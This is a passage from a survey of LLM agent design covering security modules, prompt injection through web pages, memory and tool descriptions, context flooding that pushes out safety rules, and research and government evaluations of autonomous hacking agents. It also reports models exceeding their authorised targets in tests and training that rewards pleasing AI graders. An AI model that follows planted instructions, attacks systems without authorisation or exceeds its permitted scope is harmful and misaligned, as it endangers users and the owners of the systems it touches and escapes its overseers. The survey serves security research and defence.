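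An active core-agent has all five modules and directs the model, while a passive one has only the action and security modules and does what the model or an active core-agent requests. Toolformer, a system whose model has learned to request tools, has a passive core-agent. When the model requests a calculation, the core-agent runs the calculator and returns the answer, without any plan or memory of its own. Ben Hassouna and colleagues recommend one active core-agent directing several passive ones, because several active ones would be harder to coordinate.

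The security module should check the model's inputs for attempts to override its instructions and its outputs for harmful content. It should also check that private data does not leak to outside tools. Fixed rules can do this, but people have to keep updating them as attacks change. A second model can assess context and intent better but uses more computing power.

In a passive core-agent, the security module only checks private data, so the main model has to resist hostile input on its own. If the train-booking assistant ran on a passive core-agent, the security module could keep the family's passport numbers from going to a hotel-review site. But a review containing planted instructions would reach the model unchecked, and only the model's training could keep it from following them.

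Ben Hassouna and colleagues assessed their framework without building any agents, so their evaluations don't show that the security module works. They fitted 13 existing systems into the framework and sketched five new designs. One design adds the security module of LLMSafeGuard, which rejects unsafe text while a model is still generating it, to ToolLLM, an agent that uses outside tools. They judged that the two designs would fit together without conflict, but did not test how many attacks the combination would stop or how many harmless requests it would block. They also cite a survey suggesting that screening prompts may do little against advanced jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its safety training.

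In Ben Hassouna and colleagues' classification of existing systems, seven of the nine that used external tools had no safeguard for private data. The exceptions were ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, and ChatGPT, whose internal design the researchers had to guess from its behaviour. Most of the seven were research systems, so the count is evidence that researchers neglected security, but not that makers of commercial products did.

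### More capability, more ways in

In *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) doubt that securing an agent's components one at a time is enough. They call each component "dual-use" in the unusual sense that whatever makes an agent more capable also enlarges its attack surface, the set of places where an attacker can try to interfere.

Long-term memory can carry a planted record from one session to the next as easily as it carries a user's preferences. Reflection lets an agent correct its mistakes, but an attacker who supplies the criticism can steer the agent away from its safety rules. Planning can make a small error much worse. A model that wrongly assumes a file exists may justify the assumption and build a long, consistent plan on it. An agent that searches many possible plans makes many model calls for each request, which an attacker can exploit to exhaust its computing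 resources.

Tools add the most obvious danger because they let the agent change things. Many agents act with all their user's permissions, so an agent that only needs to edit files may also be able to delete whole directories. Safeguards can also add openings for attack, since hostile text can mislead a second model that monitors the first.

Some of these risks also matter when the operator means harm. A conventional planning program, such as the one in LLM+P, has no safety training. If an operator gets the model to translate a harmful goal into the planner's formal language, the planner will search for the best plan to achieve it.

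The claim helps identify where an agent needs protection, but it is too strong as a general law. Wibowo and Polyzos survey other people's work and do not measure how much attack surface each component adds. Some additions, such as the 200-euro limit in the booking assistant's payment function, add very little. A tool that only reads data is also less dangerous than one that can delete it. Wibowo and Polyzos recommend ordinary algorithms for routine steps, because fewer calls to the model mean fewer chances to manipulate it. The danger grows mainly when a component brings in text that a stranger can influence, or lets the agent do more after reading it.

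### Whether the boundaries are real

In many agents, a problem in one module will spread to others because several of the modules are parts of the same prompt. Diagrams that draw each module as a separate box suggest otherwise. Wang and colleagues note that developers usually put both the profile and short-term memory in the prompt. DEPS, another Minecraft agent, also puts its plan there. Bădică and colleagues describe the modules as scaffolding around one general-purpose model.

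In a simple agent, the harness joins the five parts of the context from the earlier equations, $c_t = (p, g, m_t, h_t, o_t)$, into one long text, and any of them can affect the model's next action. A sentence on a web page, which arrives in $o_t$, can therefore change the plan or override the profile, even if the diagram shows influence running from the profile to the plan. Training can teach a model to resist such sentences, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but still possible.

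The parts also share a limited context window. Wibowo and Polyzos warn that an attacker can fill it with harmless conversation until the safety rules at the beginning drop out. A harness can prevent this by keeping the rules when it cuts other text.

Long-term memory and tools do have boundaries in the software, since both are outside the model. But the memory boundary ends at retrieval, when a stored record goes back into the prompt with everything else. The tool boundary is firmer because the harness can reject a request.

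Sumers and colleagues had a similar problem deciding where an agent ends and its environment begins. They suggested looking partly at who controls a thing. Wikipedia is outside the agent because other people can change it, while an offline copy that only the agent can edit counts as memory. For security, this test is more useful than the module's name, but it should also consider who influences what the agent writes. If an agent takes notes from web pages, strangers influence what goes into its memory even if only the agent can write to it.

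The usual reply is that developers can make the boundaries real by running modules as separate processes, each with its own inputs and permissions. Suppose a planner receives only the operator's profile and goal. It then chooses a plan from

$$\pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid p, g),$$

and no web page can change that plan, provided that strangers had no hand in writing $p$ or $g$. Similarly, a separate memory service could refuse changes from any module that reads outside text.

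Wibowo and Polyzos describe how a fixed workflow can limit the damage from hostile text. The developer sets the order of the steps in advance and gives each step its own prompt and a small set of tools. If hostile text takes over a step that reads hotel reviews, it still cannot make a payment because that step has no payment tool. However, the step can pass false information to the next one, which may use it without checking. They therefore recommend checks between steps, such as a rule that a database step may run only queries that read data.

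Separation makes an agent less flexible, because a planner that never receives any results cannot revise its plan. If the 9:10 train is full, the planner needs that information. To keep out planted instructions, the harness could send it a fixed code meaning "full" instead of the rail company's web page. But if the page said that the station was closed and nobody had written a code for that, the planner would carry on as though it were open. Some later defences against prompt injection trade this flexibility for a boundary that hostile text cannot cross.

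## The same design applied to hacking in research, 2023 to 2025

A penetration test demands a lot of an agent's memory and planning. It can take dozens of steps, many of them dead ends, and a detail from one server may matter only when the tester reaches another. From 2023, researchers gave agents of the standard design security tools and measured how far they got. Several also removed parts of the harness or swapped the model, so their experiments help show which parts of an agent account for its performance.

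### A task tree for long tests

In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) first tested models without a harness. They chose 13 machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two sites that offer deliberately vulnerable computers for practice, and divided the standard solutions into 182 sub-tasks. A professional tester carried out whatever the model proposed, without adding ideas, and reported the results to the model. GPT-4 broke into five of the 13 machines and completed 52% of the sub-tasks.

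The models handled single steps well, such as reading the output of a scan or spotting a common flaw in source code. Their most frequent problem was losing track of the test. Deng and colleagues recorded lost context as a cause of failure 74 times, and wrong commands, the next most frequent, 55 times. A single scanning tool can produce thousands of tokens (word fragments), so earlier findings soon dropped out of the context window. A larger window would have helped only in part, because the models also focused on whatever had come up last. They would work on one service until they had nothing left to try, and neglect what they had found elsewhere.

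PentestGPT therefore records the state of the test in a task tree, which its designers define as

$$T = (N, A)$$

Here $N$ is a set of tasks in the form of a tree, and $A$ gives each task its attributes, such as "completed", "failed" or "to do". In practice the tree is an indented list in plain English. The system works through it in a cycle:

1. The model turns the goal into a first tree.
2. After each result, the model updates the tree. The system checks that only the lowest-level tasks have changed, and if the model has altered anything higher up, it has to redo the update.
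3. The model lists the tasks that are still open and picks the most promising.
4. A separate session with the model, which receives only that task, turns it into exact steps for the tester.
5. A third session condenses the output before it goes back to the tree.

One practice machine had a file-transfer service and a web server, and a successful attack needed both. GPT-4 alone found that it could upload files through the file-transfer service but never connected this with the web server. With the tree, it examined both services, found that they held the same files, and got in.

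PentestGPT with GPT-4 broke into eight of the 13 machines, three more than GPT-4 alone, and completed 58.6% more sub-tasks. It broke into neither of the two hard machines. Without its tree, the system completed only 53.6% as many sub-tasks as the full version, fewer than GPT-4 alone, because the remaining parts filled the context with detail. Removing the session that condenses output made little difference.

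Deng and colleagues then tested PentestGPT on ten active HackTheBox machines. It solved five of them at least once in five attempts, for a total of $131.50 in model fees. A person still carried out every command, so PentestGPT was not yet a full agent. The researchers had to use jailbreaks because the models sometimes refused to help with an ordinary security test.

### Websites and known flaws

Fang, Bindu and colleagues (February 2024) reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* that an agent could hack websites without human guidance. Its 85 lines of code connected GPT-4 to a web browser, a command line and six public documents about web security. The researchers built sandboxed websites with 15 flaws and gave the agent five tries of up to ten minutes at each. It exploited 11 of the 15 (73.3%) at least once. GPT-3.5 exploited one, and eight models whose weights anyone can download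 exploited none. When the researchers removed the documents and shortened the detailed prompt, GPT-4's score fell to 13%. They also ran the agent on about 50 real websites that looked old and poorly maintained, and it found a flaw in one.

Two months later Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, moved on to flaws in real software. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that a system's owner has not yet patched. The researchers reproduced 15 of these in a sandbox and attacked them with an agent built as a ReAct loop in 91 lines of code. With the public description of each flaw, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. Without the descriptions it exploited one, or 7%. GPT-3.5 and the eight open models tested failed on all 15 even with the descriptions.

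The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of five tries worked. Single tries succeeded 40% of the time. If every try had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries would be

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

which for $p = 0.4$ and $k = 5$ is 92%, close to the actual figure. On the websites, the single-try rate of 42.7% would give 94%, well above the actual 73.3%. The agent had succeeded every time on two of those flaws and never on four others, so more tries would not have helped much. Best-of-five is a fair measure for an intruder who can retry unnoticed. On a network with good monitoring, a failed attempt may set off an alarm.

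The fall from 87% to 7% seems to reflect both a lack of knowledge and poor planning. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. It tended to settle on one type of attack and try variations of it without going back to consider others. Fang and colleagues suggested adding a planner and sub-agents.

### Planners, specialists and plan correction

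*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, describes such a system. A planning agent explores a website and decides which pages and which types of flaw to try. A manager then chooses among six agents, most of them specialists in one type of flaw with their own documents, and passes on what earlier runs found. On one site the manager ran the same specialist three times. The specialist logged in, listed some ideas and stopped in the first run, found a flaw outside the benchmark in the second, and found the benchmark's flaw in the third.

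The benchmark had 14 web flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, and the agents received no descriptions of them. The team of agents exploited 42% of the flaws in at least one of five tries, and 18% of single tries succeeded. These rates were 2 and 4.3 times those of a lone GPT-4 agent. Most of the gain depended on the planner. When the researchers called the specialists at random, the single-try rate fell to a thirteenth. Replacing the specialists with one general agent, or removing their documents, roughly halved the original rate.

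A team like this can still lose what it has learned when the job ends. *RedTeamLLM* (Challita and Parrend, 2025) describes an agent designed to learn from one test to the next. Its planner divides a task into a tree of smaller ones, and if one fails, a "plan corrector" changes the rest of the plan so that the work can continue. PentestGPT's tree served a single test, but here a memory manager stores the whole tree after the job, including what failed and why. The planner looks up similar tasks in this store before it makes its next plan.

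Challita and Parrend left plan correction and memory out of their evaluation because they considered those parts immature, so the paper has no evidence on whether they help. They tested only a separate reasoning step before each action, using GPT-4o on five easy practice machines. The agent's best of five runs got further with the reasoning step than without it on four of the machines. With the step, the agent also needed 37% to 68% fewer tool calls on four machines, but almost four times as many on the fifth.

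The RedTeamLLM design has the user approve each command and includes a switch that stops the agent. These controls help an operator who wants to use them, and the paper assumes the operator is benevolent. It also dismisses prompt injection as irrelevant on that assumption. But hostile text can come from the machine under test as well as from the user, as Pasquini and colleagues' decoy servers demonstrated.

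### Higher-level actions

Intruders in a company's network usually have to pass through several machines. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, attackers entered through a web server, found passwords on it and used them to reach the databases. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 test networks of 22 to 50 machines, including one modelled on Equifax. They found that existing agents nearly always failed on these networks.

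In the best of those agents, the model typed commands directly in a loop, using a prompt that an expert had helped write. On a sample of ten networks, between 47% and 90% of what the agent tried was irrelevant to the goal, depending on the model and the network. It also got many of the relevant steps wrong, and one early mistake could keep it from finding anything later in the chain. In one run, 108 commands added 54,000 tokens to the context.

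Incalmo lets the model choose from five high-level actions: scan a network, move to another machine, gain higher privileges, search for information, and copy data out. The model picks the next action, and ordinary programs determine how to carry it out, using a library of known exploits. Two services store what the agent has learned about the network and which routes through it look possible. The model can query them as needed, so most of that information stays out of its context.

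With Claude Sonnet 4, Incalmo captured at least one important machine or set of data in 37 of the 40 networks, compared with three for the command-line agent using the same model. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. Singer and colleagues counted a network as a success if any of five runs captured something. Incalmo succeeded in all five runs on 28 networks. It captured everything of value in only nine networks, sometimes because the model stopped after its first success.

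The larger actions mattered most. When the researchers replaced them with 19 smaller ones, such as reading a file, none of ten models succeeded on any of ten networks. Without access to the two services, the models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In another test on three networks, Sonnet 3.5 replaced all the ordinary programs and failed on every network. It could succeed on all three when it replaced only the program for moving between machines.

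Much of Incalmo's skill therefore came from software that people had written. Anthropic, which employed one of the researchers, pointed out that the researchers had designed some of the tools for these test networks, and that an attack on real networks would need new tools.

### The attack agent, module by module

By May 2025 there were enough of these systems for a survey. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes one architecture for all of them, with five modules: the model, perception, memory, reasoning and planning, and action. The table compares it with the general scheme.

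| Module | General agent | Attack agent in Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Messages, web pages, files, tool results | Security advisories and forum posts, scans and logs, program code, screenshots and audio |
| Profile | Role, rules and manner of working | No separate module |
| Memory | Notes from this task and earlier ones | Security knowledge from training; reports and maps of the target that the agent looks up during an attack |
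| Planning | Splitting the goal, revising after results, self-criticism | The same methods |
| Action | Search, code, bookings, payments | Tools that gather information, tools that change a system, tools that coordinate the others |

The hacking agents use the same planning methods as other agents, including the ReAct loop and a critic much like Reflexion's. They differ in their tools, stored knowledge and goal.

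The tools are hard to sort into safe and dangerous, because ordinary agents also read files and send web requests, and hired security testers use the same scanners and exploit libraries.

Xu and colleagues call what the model learned in training "long-term memory" and what the agent retrieves from outside "short-term memory". Wang and colleagues' survey classed the outside store as long-term memory. This difference in terms matters for safety because an operator or supplier can inspect and delete records in a database, but not knowledge in the model's weights.

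This architecture has no module for the goal or for permission to pursue it. A typical goal for RedTeamLLM is to obtain full control of the machine at a certain address, an instruction that could come from a client or a criminal. Of the 43 systems that Xu and colleagues list, they label 16 red, for attack, and 16 blue, for defence. The other 11, including PentestGPT, are purple, the usual label for work that serves both.

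### Harness or model

Most of these studies varied the harness and the model separately, keeping the other fixed. Where researchers made repeated attempts, the scores below count the best result.

| Study | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | GPT-4: 5 of 13 machines alone, 8 with PentestGPT | 2 of 13 with GPT-3.5, 8 with GPT-4 |
| Fang and colleagues, websites | GPT-4: 13% without documents or detailed prompt, 73% with both | 7% with GPT-3.5, 0% with eight open models |
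| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4: about 21% alone, 42% with the team | 0% with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 |
| Singer and colleagues | Sonnet 4: 3 of 40 networks with plain commands, 37 with Incalmo | 6 to 9 of 10 networks across ten models |

In the studies built on GPT-4, a better harness greatly helped capable models but barely helped weak ones, because a task tree is no use to a model that cannot operate the tools. Incalmo is the exception because its programs carry out the steps that weak models get wrong. Haiku 3.5, a small model, copied every database in the Equifax network with Incalmo, while the much stronger Sonnet 4 got only one file without it.

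Singer and colleagues say that Incalmo's abstractions mattered more than model size. That held for the models of the time, but by January 2026 Anthropic had run a newer model, Sonnet 4.5, on the Equifax network. Sonnet 3.5 had broken in with Incalmo, but with standard tools it stopped before finding a target. Sonnet 4.5 was capable enough to break in with the standard tools alone, and it took all the simulated personal data. It recognised the flaw at once and wrote its own exploit, without a database of exploits to consult.

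These results suggest that a harness makes up for what a model cannot yet do, and that its advantage shrinks as models improve. Pan and colleagues found with GPT-5.4 mini that changing the harness could still make a large difference in 2026. But an operator who wants to attack a network no longer needs a research team to build a harness.

### Old objections and newer models

Critics had good reasons to doubt the early numbers. The samples were tiny. Even if the 15 flaws had been a random sample, 13 successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 62% to 96%, but the researchers had picked flaws they could reproduce. The same type of lone GPT-4 agent, without descriptions of the flaws, scored 7% on those 15 and about 21% on the 14 in the later study. The researchers also withheld the prompts used in the Fang studies, in one case at OpenAI's request, which made the results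 hard for others to check.

The flaws were also already known. Zhu and colleagues called theirs "zero-day", a term for flaws that a system's owner does not know about, but each had a public catalogue entry by the time of the test and was new only to the model. In the one-day study, 11 of the 15 flaws were likewise too recent to be in GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 exploited nine of those 11, so memorised answers cannot explain that result.

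Agents struggled even though most of the targets were easy or small. *AutoPentest* (2025) ran GPT-4o on three HackTheBox machines and reported the known problem of agents repeating tasks in long runs.

The last of these objections no longer applies to newer models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, reached step 22. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, which requires only money from the operator, improved results by up to 59%.

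Exploiting one flaw from a description, the task behind the 87% from 2024, is a much smaller job than chaining dozens of steps, of which GPT-4o completed 1.7. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that the best models of two years earlier "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks".

Within months, models were finishing the whole attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. AISI has estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports AISI's estimate as 20. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM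 Evaluation* (2026) describes the harness as a standard ReAct-style agent with common security tools and a way of compressing its context on long runs. Fang and colleagues used a similar design, so most of the improvement since 2024 must have come from the models and the larger budgets.

The zero scores of open models are also out of date. AISI found that open models trailed the leading models by six to ten months in 2025 and that the gap had since narrowed, but it did not predict whether they would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that leading systems found not only known flaws but also some that its designers had not put into the benchmark.

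The objection about defences has held up better. AISI's networks have no defenders, and agents face no penalty for setting off an alarm. The attack also begins after the intruder has gained a foothold. In *AgentCyberRange* some agents got past protective software on individual machines, but such software is a weaker test than a security team that notices an intruder and responds.

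## From research prototypes to working products, 2024 to 2026

While security researchers were testing hacking agents, companies were turning the same design into products. Claude Code, Codex and the free personal assistant OpenClaw still run a loop much like ReAct's. Developers mostly changed the software around the loop, called the harness: how it keeps text within the context window, where it stores notes and how it connects tools. Planning moved from the harness into the model's training.

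### Memory: summaries, files and search

*MemGPT* (2023) was an early way to handle a full context window. It borrowed from operating systems, which let programs use more memory than a computer has by moving data between main memory and a slower disk. MemGPT treats the context window as main memory and an outside store as the disk. When the window is nearly full, the harness alerts the model, which can then save important facts with a tool call. The harness then removes the oldest messages, leaving a summary in the context and the originals in the store, where the model can search for them. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), MemGPT later became a platform called Letta, and other researchers developed the idea further. HiAgent, for example, organises an agent's working memory by subgoal.

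Summarising long conversations, usually called "compaction", is now a standard part of coding agents. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model receives the whole conversation and writes a shorter version that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs and leaves out repetitive tool results. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Like Du, Anthropic warns that summaries can lose details that matter later.

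Notes in files are safer from this kind of loss, because the agent can reread the file after any number of summaries. *Common Strategies for Context Management* describes a Claude agent that kept exact tallies over thousands of steps while playing Pokémon. Manus, a general-purpose agent, uses the file system as its main store. *Context Engineering* explains that it also keeps a to-do list and repeats it in the context, so the plan stays among the latest text. The weakness is that the model must decide what to write down and organise it well enough to find it later.

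Retrieval has become simpler in coding agents. Generative Agents and Voyager ranked stored records by embeddings, but Claude Code mostly keeps file names in its context and opens files when it needs them, using ordinary search commands. This avoids an index that can go out of date, but searching takes time and depends on the model choosing useful search terms.

*PRO-LONG* (2026) tested a simple version of this on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The harness logs everything the agent sees and does, and the agent searches the log with code. This raised a standard coding agent's score by 18 points. Adding note-taking tools or a persistent workspace made little further difference. A complete log suits a game with fixed rules, but an assistant that works for a family for years also has to notice when facts change. LongMemEval, a benchmark of long-term memory,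 tests this and the ability to decline questions that the records cannot answer.

### Profile: instruction files and skills

In coding agents, part of the profile is a text file in the project's folder, called CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex and several other products. Programmers use it to record how to run the tests, which style to follow and which folders to leave alone. The harness loads the file at the start of each session, so Claude Code's documentation recommends putting lasting rules there rather than in the conversation, where compaction may remove them. Like the rest of the profile, the file cannot enforce these rules.

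A long instruction file takes up space even when most of it is irrelevant. Anthropic introduced "skills" in October 2025 to deal with this. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions, and often with scripts or reference documents as well. Suppose a company has a skill for preparing invoices:

1. At the start of a session, the harness puts only the skill's name and a short description into the context.
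2. A user asks for an invoice. The model matches the request to the description and opens the full instructions.
3. The instructions mention a script that calculates sales tax. The model runs the script without having to read its code.

A company can therefore install hundreds of skills, since each adds only a few lines to the prompt. Voyager's library worked similarly, but its agent wrote every program itself and stored it only after a check, whereas people write and share most skills for current products. A skill contains both instructions for the model and code for the harness to run, so it belongs to two modules, and whoever wrote it can influence both.

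### Action: shells, browsers and a common connector

The most useful tool in a coding agent is the shell, the command line for running other programs. An agent can use it to search files, run tests, install software and send requests over the internet, so the harness needs few other tools. This range of uses also makes the shell hard to restrict. Developers can limit a payment function to sums of 200 euros or less, but a rule for a shell has to cover every effect a command might have. They therefore put the shell in a sandbox or have the user approve commands.

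Many programs have no command line, so agents also operate programs through their graphical interfaces. In computer use, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs a click at certain coordinates or some text to type, and the harness performs that action and takes another screenshot. Browser agents often also get a text description of the page that lists its buttons and fields.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI's demonstrations include filling in a US tax form, looking for a flat and finding a paediatrician. The newer model still failed more than a quarter of the benchmark's tasks, and errors are more serious in a tax form than in a flat search.

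Clicking through screens is a slow way to use services such as calendars, databases and payroll systems. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to them. Anyone, including the owner of a service, can write a small program called an MCP server for it. When an agent connects, the server sends a list of its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The harness adds this list to the model's context. If the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

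Connecting ten agents to fifty services could take $10 \times 50 = 500$ separate connectors without a shared standard. If they all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each agent and each service needs only one adapter, or 60 in all. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP in 2025.

Tool descriptions use up context, however. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, an agent with many connected tools used 150,000 tokens, but only about 2,000 when it loaded just the descriptions it needed from files. The descriptions also come from whoever runs the server, so each new connection adds another party's text to the agent's context.

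### Planning moves into the model

The builders of PentestGPT and similar agents wrote planning code because the models lost track of long tasks. In 2025, developers were still getting large gains from simple aids. *Common Strategies for Context Management* reports an improvement of up to 54% on one benchmark when Anthropic gave Claude a "think" tool, which only stores a note the model writes to itself. The tool turns ReAct's thought step into a tool call. Developers have trained newer models to reason between tool calls without such a tool.

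The method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task in a harness, an automatic check scores the result, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Companies do not publish their exact recipes, but the basic version changes the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(R(\tau) - b\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

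Here $\tau$ is a complete attempt, $R(\tau)$ is its score, and $b$ is the average score of several attempts at the same task. The sum runs over every action in the attempt. Suppose a model tries to repair a program sixteen times, and four of the repairs pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so $b = 0.25$. Every action in the four successful attempts gets a weight of $+0.75$, and every action in the other twelve gets $-0.25$.

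If the model breaks something during an attempt, reads the error message, repairs the damage and passes, it becomes more likely to read such messages and make such repairs again, even though the formula has no term for plans. Over many thousands of tasks, the model learns habits that a programmer once had to write into the harness.

Some models now write their own planning software. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, when it could run code, wrote a program to find routes in a maze game with guards. It then added one program for combat and another to model the guards' patrols, and used a fourth to compare its predictions with what had happened. Voyager's designers had built the cycle of writing, testing and storing code into the harness, but GPT-6 Astra arrived at a similar cycle by itself, separately for each game.

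This kind of training rewards whatever the check measures, which may differ from what the user wants. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that the later GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing work that AI graders rate highly, and that it often goes beyond its task. The measurements he collects are more mixed. On one benchmark of professional work, the model scored four times the previous best on alignment, largely because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data.

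OpenAI tested for the same fault by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the finished product's safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Training can evidently reduce the problem, at least in situations that resemble the test.

### A lead agent and its helpers

A large task can fill one context window with details that matter only briefly. Many products therefore have a lead agent write instructions for several sub-agents, each of which works in its own context and returns a short report. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens on a search and return one or two thousand. Sub-agents can also save their full results in files and send back only a reference, so the lead agent does not have to copy everything.

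Delegation works well when the parts of a task are independent. To list the board members of a hundred companies, a lead agent can give ten companies to each of ten helpers. *Context Engineering* reports that such a team scored 90.2% higher than a single agent in Anthropic's internal test on research questions. But the team had more computation. Anthropic estimated that its multi-agent system used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and found in a related browsing test that the number of tokens explained most of the variation in scores. Some of the improvement probably came from reading more, which a single agent might also have done if allowed more tokens.

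Programming is harder to divide, because a change in one file often affects another. If two helpers make different assumptions about the same function, the lead agent may not detect the conflict until the tests fail. Short reports also omit how a helper reached its result, including any rule it broke.

### Errors over a hundred steps

Errors accumulate in current agents as they did in Auto-GPT. Models now make fewer mistakes per step, but their tasks are much longer. With independent steps that each succeed 99% of the time, and no repairs, the chance of completing 100 steps is

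$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Raising the reliability of each step is one way to improve this. Another is to repair mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, the chance of completing $n$ steps becomes

$$\big(1 - 0.01\,(1 - r)\big)^n$$

| Errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

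An agent that corrects nine errors in ten can take ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. This helps explain why agents became useful for programming first. A compiler or a set of tests reports many errors immediately, and version control, which stores earlier copies of the code, lets the agent undo them. An agent that emails the wrong person gets no error message and cannot take the email back.

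METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates an agent's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4, from March 2023, had a time horizon of four minutes. By late February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest, at 14 hours and 30 minutes. Developers have released several stronger models since, so this figure probably understates what the best agents can do in December. The estimate is also imprecise because there are few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more.

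For a success rate of 80%, Opus 4.6's horizon was only 1 hour and 3 minutes. The simple arithmetic predicts a smaller gap. If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, a model with a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would have an 80% horizon of

$$14.5 \times \log_2(1/0.8) \approx 4.7 \text{ hours}$$

The real figure is less than a quarter of that. Opus 4.6 evidently failed some fairly short tasks and completed some very long ones, so its failures depended on the kind of task as well as the number of steps. An agent that worked alone for a day on one project may not be able to work alone for an hour on another.

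### The same model at 70% and 100%

ARC-AGI-3 allows an unusually clean comparison of harnesses because the same models played its games under two of them. Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% in November 2026. It used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

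Memory accounts for almost all of the difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's low score of 7.8% in the official test to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

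| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, also varied how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. On the adapted harness this hardly mattered, and the model scored 96.7% even with reasoning turned off. On the standard harness the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The second-lowest reasoning setting did worse than no reasoning, perhaps because a model that reasons in private loses that reasoning after each move. Runs on the adapted harness were also about 3.7 times as fast.

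ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and which one to use depends on the question. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defended its standard settings as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and argued that a truly general system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI recommends comparing models with their reasoning kept and compaction turned on, because it considers those settings closest to real-world use of its products. The adapted score is the better guide to what an agent can do in practice, whether for a programmer or an intruder, because operators can choose their harness.

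Coding benchmarks seem to show the opposite. The SWE-agent team, which had built an early agent for repairing software, later wrote mini-SWE-agent in about a hundred lines of Python. Its only tool is the shell, and it simply adds each result to the conversation. With the best models of late 2025, it solved more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Far more elaborate systems had similar scores.

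The two results are consistent because the tasks differ in where information is kept. In a coding task, the files, test results and version history stay on the computer, so an agent can look up anything that has left its context. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness has no files or tools, so anything it discards is lost unless the model put it in its notes. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified are also short enough that nothing has to leave the context. A simple harness can therefore be enough if it does not discard what the model needs, which is also how *PRO-LONG* did so well with little more than a log.

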